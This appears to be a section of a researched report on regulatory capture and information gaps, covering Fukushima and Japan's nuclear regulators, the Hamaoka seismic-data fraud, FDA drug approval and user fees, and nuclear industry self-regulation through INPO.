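In July 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected reactors for General Electric, told the Japanese government that TEPCO had concealed damage at Fukushima Daiichi. Officials gave TEPCO his name and relied largely on the company to investigate the allegation. The public heard nothing until August 2002, when NISA announced 29 suspected cases of false inspection or repair records at TEPCO's plants. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by the following spring the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

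Only an insider could easily report hidden conduct like this. By giving TEPCO Sugaoka's name, the officials made it riskier for other insiders to come forward, which weakened one of the few sources of information the company didn't control.

### The estimate of a 15-metre wave

The government licensed Fukushima Daiichi between 1966 and 1972 on the assumption that no tsunami there would exceed 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a port 40 km away after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. TEPCO later raised the figure using the civil engineers' method, which counted only tsunamis with reliable historical records. In July 2002 a government earthquake-research body warned that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one.

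TEPCO tested that idea in 2008 by taking a model of an earthquake source about 200 km to the north, moving it to the sea off Fukushima and calculating the resulting tsunami. A second calculation used a reconstruction of the Jogan tsunami, which struck the region in 869.

| TEPCO's estimate | Basis | When NISA heard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7 m, later 6.1 m | Civil engineers' method of 2002 | 2002 |
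| More than 9 m | The Jogan tsunami of 869 | August–September 2009 |
| More than 15 m | Earthquake source moved south to Fukushima | 7 March 2011 at the earliest |

The government's advisers knew about the Jogan tsunami by June 2009, when Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government institute, demanded to know why a panel on nuclear regulation had ignored it. TEPCO's timeline records that the company explained the tsunami to NISA that August and September. The Investigation Committee found that NISA received TEPCO's trial calculations then, and more in March 2011, but did not ask for specific measures, such as construction work.

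TEPCO met NISA for 30 or 40 minutes on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident. *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012) reported that TEPCO presented a three-page paper with estimates of up to 10 metres and promised a new assessment of the plant by October. Masaru Kobayashi, who headed NISA's earthquake-safety section, said he had not seen the estimates before and told TEPCO that a speedy response was necessary "if these numbers are true". TEPCO's spokeswoman replied that the government had not ordered any immediate action. Asia & Japan Watch's *TEPCO warned of big tsunami 4 days prior to March 11* cited a NISA official who later said the paper warned of a wave above 10 metres. Neither account shows that TEPCO gave NISA the 15-metre figure even at this meeting.

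TEPCO had reasons for treating the number as provisional. It called the calculation hypothetical because the standard method did not include such an earthquake off Fukushima and nobody had settled on a model of its source. In June 2009 it asked the civil engineers to develop one. The cabinet committee's final report, *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, explains that seismologists also disagreed about the 2002 warning. Some thought a magnitude 8 tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench, others expected one only where earlier ones were on record, and hardly anyone expected a magnitude 9.

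TEPCO also estimated in a probability study that a tsunami above the design height had roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year, which it considered a low risk. Over 40 years that comes to about 1 in 250, a significant chance when a single wave can disable the pumps, switchboards and backup generators of several reactors at once. TEPCO waited for better science without making the plant safe against such a wave. Waiting can be reasonable if a utility makes cheap improvements in the meantime, such as installing watertight doors or putting generators on higher ground.

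### The Diet commission's case for capture

The Diet commission called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Its best evidence was that regulators had decided plants need not prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, known as a station blackout, and had then asked the operators to write the justification. Such a blackout destroyed the reactors. The commission also found that utilities had fought new safety rules through their trade association because they feared the rules would interrupt operations and strengthen residents' lawsuits against them.

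The evidence on station blackout meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The public had an interest in reactors that could survive a long power failure, but the regulators decided not to require this, using reasons the operators supplied. The lobbying is direct evidence of the industry's intent. It is harder to establish how much the lobbying changed the outcome, because the regulators had spent years assuring the public that reactors were safe and so had their own motives for avoiding new rules.

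In 1992 the government began asking operators to plan for severe accidents, meaning those beyond what a plant was designed to withstand. The plans were voluntary and covered only causes inside the plant, such as mechanical failure, and not earthquakes or tsunamis. The Investigation Committee noted that people can take an effort to improve safety as an admission that the old arrangements were unsafe, which may explain some of the reluctance to go further. An operator facing lawsuits would want to avoid that admission, and so would the agency that had approved the plant.

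The tsunami estimate is weaker evidence of capture. NISA responded feebly to what it heard in 2009, but TEPCO held the most alarming figure, and experts disagreed. Too little information, too little expertise and too much patience at NISA could together have produced the same result without pressure from TEPCO.

The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, obscured its findings with a preface to the English edition that called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and traced it to Japanese habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming culture let the people who had made the decisions escape responsibility. The Onagawa plant supports his objection. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, worked under the same regulator and in the same national culture, but had built the plant on ground about 14 metres above the sea. Onagawa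 shut down safely, although it was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi was.

### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have mostly declined to hold the state or TEPCO's executives legally responsible, although the company has had to compensate victims. Three of the first four appeal courts to consider the state's liability found that it was liable for failing to make TEPCO act. In June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned those rulings by three votes to one. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered protection based on the 2008 estimate, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall designed for a smaller wave coming mainly from the south-east, and the real tsunami would still have flooded the plant. The dissenting judge thought the government could also have required watertight buildings.

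That ruling depended on whether an order would have prevented the accident. The majority did not decide whether the government should have foreseen the tsunami or clear NISA of capture. An agency can favour an industry for years and still not be liable for a particular harm if its leniency didn't cause it.

Three former TEPCO executives stood trial for professional negligence after a citizens' panel overrode prosecutors, who had declined to charge them. A Tokyo court acquitted them in 2019, finding that they could not have foreseen the tsunami with enough certainty to oblige them to shut down the plant. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two surviving defendants in March 2025. In 2022, a court hearing a separate shareholder suit found the 2002 earthquake warning reliable enough to require action and ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo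 High Court overturned that award in June 2025, also finding that the tsunami had not been sufficiently foreseeable.

These judgments weaken the Diet commission's claim that the disaster "could and should have been foreseen". They affect its evidence about station blackout much less, because a plant needs backup power whatever causes the outage.

### A separate authority

In September 2012, Japan replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a five-member commission attached to the Environment Ministry. The prime minister appoints its members with the Diet's consent. The law barred secretariat staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, with exceptions in the first five years. This removed one reason for staff to please the industry ministry, but most of them came from NISA, and the rule could not change their previous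 experience.

Rules that took effect in 2013 made severe-accident measures compulsory and applied the new standards to old plants. Every reactor needed a fresh review before it could restart. By the end of 2024, 14 of the 54 reactors in service before the accident had restarted. In November 2024 the NRA formally refused a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under the Tsuruga 2 reactor. The single refusal in 12 years is weak evidence of leniency, because owners had scrapped many reactors without asking for a review. The NRA also barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant from 2021 to 2023 because of security failures there.

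The NRA's independence has been less convincing on national policy. In 2022 it acknowledged that its staff had met industry ministry officials privately about letting reactors run for more than 60 years, before the commissioners discussed the change in public. The commissioners approved the change the next year by four votes to one. An elected government is entitled to choose longer operation, but the private meetings made it harder to tell who had shaped the accompanying safety rules.

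Some critics think the reform left the regulator too distant from operators. A ten-year review published by the International House of Japan (2026) describes "homework" regulation, in which the authority sets demands like school assignments and operators do what is needed to pass. Operators then lose any reason to improve safety further, and struggle to propose better rules in public because few people trust them. Distance makes it harder for a company to win over its regulator, but it can also leave the regulator with only the information the company chooses to submit.

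### The earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant stands in the zone where the government expects a great earthquake along the Nankai Trough. The company applied to restart the No. 4 reactor in February 2014 and No. 3 in June 2015. In September 2023 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) approved the company's estimate of the strongest shaking the plant might face, 1,200 gal (a unit of acceleration), according to The Straits Times' *Central Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*. That estimate determines how strong the plant's buildings and equipment must be.

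Chubu told the NRA that it had calculated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average. A committee of outside lawyers found in September 2026 that Chubu employees had first picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

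Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs its model 200 times and the results average 1,300 gal. It picks a run that gave 1,000, adds 19 more that average about 1,000, and submits those 20. All 20 calculations are genuine and the chosen wave is close to their average, so the regulator can check them all without finding an error. To detect the selection, it would have to see the other 180 runs or produce its own.

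The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) approved the estimate after more than nine years of review and learned of the problem only because a whistleblower contacted it in February 2025. *Japan's Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (The Japan News, 2026) reported that NRA staff interviewed the whistleblower and questioned Chubu repeatedly, and that the company admitted misconduct that December. The NRA suspended its review the same month, and its chairman said in January 2026 that it would scrap the screening. In Sugaoka's earlier case, the government took two years to make the allegations public and gave his name to the company involved.

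Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, suggested another reason why the manipulation had gone unnoticed. He told The Japan News that earthquake data of this kind require such specialised knowledge that misconduct can grow where a company lacks internal checks (*Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data*, 2026). The lawyers found that workers felt senior management was pushing them to manipulate the data (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026).

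The lawyers confirmed improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. They could not judge the other 17 because too few records survived, according to 张 (2026), in *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, a dispatch from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Chubu announced that its president and chairman would resign and that it would withdraw both restart applications.

The affair suggests that separating the regulator from the ministry did not close the information gap. It is poor evidence that the industry has captured the NRA, since Chubu worked hard to deceive the authority and lost its restart review when the authority found out. In December 2026 Japanese media, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NRA's secretariat had placed the violation in the most serious of its four categories and expected to penalize Chubu before the end of the year.

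## The US Food and Drug Administration: proof before sale

The Japanese authority that reviewed Hamaoka could check only the calculations Chubu Electric chose to submit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more control over the evidence it sees. A company can't sell a new medicine until the FDA agrees that human trials have shown it is safe and works, and the agency can influence how the company designs those trials. People who want governments to approve AI models before release often point to the FDA, because it has narrowed the information gap more than most regulators have.

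### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

American law had required safety data on new drugs since 1938, but a company could start selling a drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had just joined the FDA. She thought the safety data were insufficient and returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She kept doing so for more than a year while Merrell complained to her superiors.

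Kelsey had no evidence of birth defects at first. She objected because the data were poor, and later because of reports of nerve damage in British patients. Her delay gave doctors abroad time to discover that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. By then it had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials, which needed no permission from the FDA.

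Congress closed both gaps that October. It required companies to prove that a drug worked, with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies, and gave the FDA power over testing in people. It also ended the automatic approval of drugs when the agency did not respond.

### Why companies hand over the evidence

The process now works roughly like this:

1. The company files its laboratory and animal results and a plan for testing the drug in people. The FDA can stop the trial before it starts.
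2. Small trials look for a tolerable dose. The company then usually meets the FDA to discuss the large trials, including which patients to enrol, what to compare the drug with and which result will count as success.
3. The company runs the large trials and pays for them.
4. It submits an application with all its trial results, the drug's chemistry and the manufacturing method.
5. FDA doctors and statisticians analyse the data themselves, and sometimes consult outside advisers. The agency approves the drug for particular uses and doses, asks for more evidence or refuses.

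*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that drug applications can exceed 100,000 pages and cites an estimate that about 90% of the drugs that enter human trials are never approved. A file that long can cause the information overload that Wagner described. But an FDA reviewer who can't find an answer in it can ask the company, which has a strong incentive to reply.

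Requiring approval before sale changes what a company gains by withholding evidence. The firm in the earlier example profited from hiding a defect because the regulator would probably never find out. If it had needed approval first, it would have earned nothing by staying silent, and the regulator wouldn't have had to catch it.

The company may still be tempted to submit flattering evidence. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, and the company tests it on 20 unrelated measures. The chance that it appears to work on at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company must name a single measure before the trial starts, the chance falls to 5%, and if the drug must also succeed in two separate trials, it falls to 0.25%. Chubu picked its seismic waves after seeing the results. Naming the measure in advance is meant to prevent that kind of selection.

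Trials still miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of seeing no such death. Neither the company nor the agency then knows about the risk, and by the time either finds out, the drug is on sale and the agency has lost its strongest bargaining position.

### Reputation as a source of power

Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who set the test for capture with David Moss, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's power depends both on the law and on what scientists, doctors, politicians and companies believe about its competence. A company with more drugs in development will often change a trial after an informal remark from a reviewer, because it might lose the agency's trust even if it won in court. Kelsey's refusal became famous in 1962 and added greatly to the FDA's standing.

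Reputation also gives officials a reason to resist companies. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, it gives the inspector more to lose by reporting dishonestly, because a company can't easily compensate an agency for the disgrace of approving another drug as harmful as thalidomide.

Not everyone accepts this favourable picture. Angell, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, and Carpenter argued over the book in the New York Review of Books. Carpenter denied that the agency's leaders were passive and pointed out that warning letters about consumer advertising had more than doubled since 2008.

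### Fees and deadlines

Reviews became slower as the agency asked for more evidence. In 1991 they took 33 months on average, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Drug companies and patients' groups, including AIDS activists, wanted faster decisions, but Congress was reluctant to pay for more reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies paid fees and the FDA promised in return to decide 90% of applications on time. The deadline was 12 months for most new drugs, later cut to 10, and six months for "priority" drugs. By 2001 the average review took 19 months.

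Company fees now pay for about 77% of the FDA's drug review. In the 2025 fiscal year, the agency spent $1.360 billion in fees and $399 million in public money on this work, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The FDA's reviewers are still public employees, unlike Boeing's designees.

The fees do not directly reward approval. A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. In 2025, the fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million, according to *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins* (2025) from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The FDA pools the money, and a statutory formula sets the total it aims to collect each year.

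The fee law expires every five years, which gives industry more influence. The FDA negotiates the next agreement with companies before Congress votes on it. Slides from the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* describe the fees as paying for services that "directly benefit fee payers" and promise "No discussion of policy" in the negotiations. Policy is hard to keep out, since the length of a review determines how long officials can spend looking for problems.

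### Drugs approved just before the deadline

If reviewers rush to meet deadlines, drugs approved just before a deadline should have more safety problems later. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. They reported that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if it led the FDA to add a black-box warning, its most serious label warning, or if it led to the drug's withdrawal from the market.

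The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers, and one of its officials said the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's records were missing many too. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result substantially.

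A longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), began by examining the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, a drug still awaiting approval was eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four, and that likelihood then fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. No such peak existed before 1992. For other drugs, the peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when the deadline did, which is good evidence that the deadline caused the peak.

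They then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval, adjusting for the disease treated, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. The table gives estimates for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the study's standard errors. A ratio of 1 means no difference from other drugs.

| Later event | Ratio | Approximate range |
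| --- | --- | --- |
| New black-box warning | 3.27 (odds) | 1.2–8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 (odds) | 1.5–32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 (rate) | 1.1–2.6 |
| A form of the drug discontinued | 1.54 (odds) | 0.8–2.9 |

Few drugs are ever withdrawn, and the range around the withdrawal figure is so wide that the true effect could be modest. The FDA also didn't choose at random which drugs to approve at the last minute. A risky drug may take longer to review and cause more harm later even if its review wasn't rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching similar drugs, but acknowledged that they couldn't rule out hidden differences.

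In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-examined the question with what they considered cleaner data and better controls, and found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also criticised the 2008 study, so both sides had already taken positions in the dispute.

Reviewers also seem to rush when no fee depends on their speed. Cohen and colleagues found that agencies in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. None of these agencies had a formal target for December. Drugs approved in such surges had more reported side effects, including deaths. Cohen and colleagues suspect that officials were finishing pending work before the new year, and roughly estimate that this causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year.

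Deadlines clearly change when the FDA approves drugs, and they may well make some approvals less safe, though nobody has measured that effect precisely. This does not show capture. Both industry and patients wanted the deadlines and helped negotiate them, and Congress voted for them in public. Whether the deadlines harmed the public on balance is also disputed, because slow reviews cause deaths too.

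### The cost of caution

Suppose a new drug will save 2,000 lives a year if it is safe, but there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden defect that would kill 10,000 people before anyone noticed. Another year of trials would show whether it has the defect. On average, approving the drug now would cause 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 deaths, while waiting would fail to prevent 0.95 × 2,000 = 1,900. Waiting saves more lives only if the chance of a defect exceeds one in six.

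An official who cares about her reputation may still wait when the chance is 5%. If she approves a defective drug, the victims can be identified and their families can testify before Congress. If she delays a good one, people die of a disease they already had and almost nobody blames the FDA. Fear of disgrace helps the agency resist companies, but it can also make the agency too slow to approve good drugs.

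The main studies comparing the two errors favour the user fees. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access under the first two fee laws saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons lost no more than about 56,000. Philipson and Sun estimated a monetary gain of $18–31 billion against a safety cost of at most $5.6–16.6 billion. Sun and Philipson (2010), in *Cost of Caution*, a study for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, estimated the monetary value of the years of life patients lose to slow approval. Tomas Philipson worked on all three studies, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

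The supposed upper limit on the harm is also doubtful. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in The Lancet in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If only 10,000 of those patients died, each losing ten years, Vioxx alone took 100,000 years of life, nearly twice the limit for all withdrawn drugs combined. Graham's estimate depended on modelling, and a slower FDA might have approved Vioxx anyway, but one widely used drug can reverse the result of the calculation.

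Some delays may not protect anyone. Tabarrok's *An FDA Report Card* compared 12 of the agency's review divisions and found that their performance varied widely. This is a reason to check whether the slower divisions were wasting time, though it doesn't prove that they were, because the divisions handle different diseases.

### Aducanumab

In March 2019 the biotechnology company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, because an independent committee found that they were unlikely to succeed. Later data from one trial suggested that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, but the other trial showed no benefit. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 under the name Aduhelm.

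The fullest account of what happened in between is *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, both then chaired by Democrats. It is based on more than 500,000 pages of FDA and company records. At a conference two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research discussed the results with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, and Dunn suggested a formal meeting. From July 2019 to July 2020, FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. The total is unknown because the FDA lacked a "clear record" of informal contacts.

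The FDA is supposed to shape trials, so frequent contact is normal and often useful. The briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers is harder to defend. FDA and Biogen staff wrote it together, and in October 2020 FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph the agency had drafted into the company's section. The document did not adequately represent the doubts of the FDA's own statisticians. Even so, no adviser voted to recommend ordinary approval when they met that November.

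In April 2021 an internal FDA council also responded unfavorably to ordinary approval. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen that it would consider "accelerated approval" instead. This allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it changes a biological marker in a way that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab removed amyloid plaque from the brain, but the trials had not settled whether this helped patients. The FDA granted accelerated approval that June, after nine months of considering the drug for ordinary approval.

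The agency also approved the drug for "people with Alzheimer's disease", although Biogen had tested it only in people at early stages of the disease. Biogen staff privately doubted that such a broad label was justified, but the company did not object. It set the price at $56,000 a year and estimated that annual sales could peak at $18 billion.

In December 2020, the consumer group Public Citizen complained about the FDA's closeness to Biogen, prompting an internal review. HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm* reported that Biogen later quoted the review's conclusion that there was no evidence of inappropriate contact before the company applied for approval. The review also found that the amount of collaboration was atypical and that the joint document was inappropriate. According to Public Citizen, the health department's inspector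 general opened a separate inquiry in August 2021.

The FDA had the trial data, its statisticians saw that the evidence was weak, and its advisers publicly agreed, so a lack of information can't explain this approval. Officials who had worked closely with Biogen for a year appear to have come to share the company's hopes for the drug, which resembles cultural capture. But they may have believed in the amyloid theory from the start, and many patients with no other treatment wanted the drug. A single approval also doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

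Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited the consequences of the approval by restricting its coverage of Aduhelm. Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022) described the restriction as effectively dooming the drug's commercial prospects. Medicare had not worked with Biogen on the application, and Biogen estimated that the drug could have cost Medicare $12 billion in one year. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would give up the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit. It said it was moving resources to other treatments and that the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

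### Fewer staff and faster reviews

In 2025 the Trump administration eliminated 3,500 FDA posts, nearly 20% of the workforce, according to *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF. Fees cover most of the cost of drug review, which limited its loss of funding. Payroll spending from the fees rose by about 6%, to $972 million. In talks in February 2026, industry representatives asked the FDA to explain the increase in light of the layoffs, RAPS reported. The FDA's drug centre also filled only one of four reviewer posts meant to help it handle a growing workload.

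Meanwhile, in June 2025, the agency announced vouchers that would cut the review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two. A company could qualify if its product served a national priority, such as making more medicines in the United States. One or two months is about as long as the 1938 law gave Kelsey, although a drug no longer gets automatic approval if the reviewer misses the deadline. The vouchers also let the FDA's leaders choose which companies get the fastest reviews, so companies have a new reason to seek their favor.

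FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said in 2025 that he wanted lower fees, partly to help small companies. Researchers at Yale replied that the agency needed the money to do its work after the layoffs, according to RAPS's *Yale experts urge reforming, not gutting PDUFA*. Lower fees would reduce the FDA's financial dependence on industry only if Congress replaced the lost income. Otherwise, fewer reviewers would face the same deadlines.

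Those deadlines look likely to stay. The next fee agreement keeps them and adds outside assessments of what determines whether a drug is approved on its first attempt, according to *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), a summary by BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association. The present law expires in September 2027, and the FDA can't keep collecting the fees without a new one.

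## Industry self-regulation: nuclear operators and chemical companies

American nuclear operators and chemical companies set up private schemes to check themselves, alongside their public regulators. Electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Chemical companies adopted a code called Responsible Care after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. INPO has many admirers. Researchers who tested Responsible Care found no reduction in pollution and a possible reduction in accidents.

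### Shared reputations and free riders

A disaster at one company can hurt its competitors, because outsiders can't easily tell a careful company from a careless one. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites research showing that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company making the recall. Shares in electric utilities fell after the Three Mile Island accident. The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) said the accident had taught operators that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

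A shared reputation gives companies a reason to set up a self-regulation scheme but not to obey it. Suppose an industry has 100 equal firms, and one firm's spending $5 million on safety improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $20 million to all the firms combined. That firm's share is only $200,000, so it does better to free ride, spending nothing and benefiting from what the others spend. A firm with 30% of the industry would gain $6 million and might spend the money, but its small competitors would still hold back unless someone could detect and penalize them.

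### How INPO puts pressure on its members

INPO sends a team to each nuclear station roughly every two years. The team combines INPO's own specialists with experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who know where problems tend to go unnoticed. They watch people work, read records and compare the station with INPO's standards. The industry helps draft those standards, but INPO makes the final decision, according to slides published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

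INPO then grades the station from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but discusses them with the operators' chief executives at a meeting they must all attend. Those with poorly performing stations have to explain to the others what went wrong and how they will fix it (Claims Journal, 2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear station but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. Boeing's chief project engineer didn't know that MCAS relied on a single sensor. INPO makes it harder for a company's leaders to stay unaware of such problems because it takes its findings directly to the chief executive.

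INPO can't fine an operator or close a plant, but a bad grade can cost the operator money. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed insurance rates among its means of holding members to account, along with grades and pressure from other operators. When an insurer charges more for a badly run plant, the owner pays for some of the risk even if no accident happens.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can impose a much larger penalty by shutting a plant down. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), reported that INPO had twice shown the agency its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

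The fullest account of INPO is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on more than 100 interviews. Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He could describe a secretive organisation from the inside, but interviews can't show how many accidents it prevented.

### Two years of warnings at Peach Bottom

Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, reports in its *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* that INPO inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Pennsylvania nuclear station in December 1984 and called the problems longstanding. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the agency charged no violation.

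INPO also listed 431 shortfalls at the station, 141 of them involving staff performance, according to Three Mile Island Alert. INPO's president, Zack Pate, warned the head of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the station, that performance would not improve until he personally acknowledged the need for change.

The NRC shut the Philadelphia Electric station on 31 March 1987, after a tip that operators were sleeping on duty. They had also played video games and fought with rubber bands and paper balls. INPO returned that October and, according to Three Mile Island Alert, found that the company had done little to hold its senior managers accountable. INPO then condemned the management in a report to the company's directors. In early 1988 the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early.

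INPO had identified the decline more than two years before the shutdown, at a time when the NRC was overlooking a sleeping operator. But INPO's private criticism didn't change the company until the NRC stopped it from selling the plant's electricity. INPO's later report probably hurt the company more because the plant was already closed. INPO's warnings were confidential, so people living nearby couldn't press for an earlier shutdown.

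### How much safer, and why

US reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time in the three years before 2010, according to Claims Journal. Utility executives gave the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) much of the credit for the increase. The figure measures output, which partly reflects safety because equipment failures and emergency shutdowns stop a reactor from generating. However, a company can also raise output by postponing a necessary inspection.

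No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is weaker evidence of a large safety improvement than it seems. In 1985 an NRC commissioner said the agency put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50%, according to POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a critical report by a watchdog group. If safety had not improved since then, there would have been a 50% chance of 20 years without such an accident and a 25% chance of 40. The absence of a meltdown is therefore consistent with either a large or a small improvement.

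It is even harder to work out how much of any improvement came from INPO. Every nuclear utility joined, so there are no American reactors outside the scheme for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

Market incentives also changed after states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in several safety measures at these reactors with changes at reactors that the utilities kept. It found that safety improved at the sold reactors after the sales and that they generated more electricity.

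A utility with regulated prices can often pass the cost of an outage to its customers, while an independent company loses the revenue. In a shorter summary, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, Hausman argues that managers in competitive markets therefore gain by avoiding safety incidents. She is more cautious there, writing that safety did not worsen and may have improved. Both groups of reactors belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC, so neither body can easily explain the difference. The profit motive can evidently favour safety when a fault quickly costs the owner money.

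### Davis-Besse and the cost of secrecy

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure coolant. The acid had been corroding the steel for years, and rust had repeatedly clogged air filters in the reactor building. Neither INPO's visiting teams nor the NRC's inspectors at the plant had stopped the corrosion.

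NRC staff had drafted an order in late 2001 to close the plant by the end of the year so that workers could check the lid for cracks. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its next refuelling, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general found that the NRC's wish to save the company money had strongly influenced this decision. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

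The NRC was therefore both deceived and too accommodating, as the FAA had been with Boeing. In a May 2004 report, reprinted in a U.S. Senate hearing record, Congress's audit office called on the NRC to respond more aggressively. The NRC's threat to close a plant strengthens INPO's criticism only if the agency is willing to anger an owner who loses money, and at Davis-Besse it hesitated.

INPO and an industry advisory group also wrote *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which describes the attitudes and habits that keep a plant safe. Such guidance is public, but INPO's assessments of individual plants are not. INPO gave some of its reports to the NRC on condition that the agency kept them private. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for access, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them.

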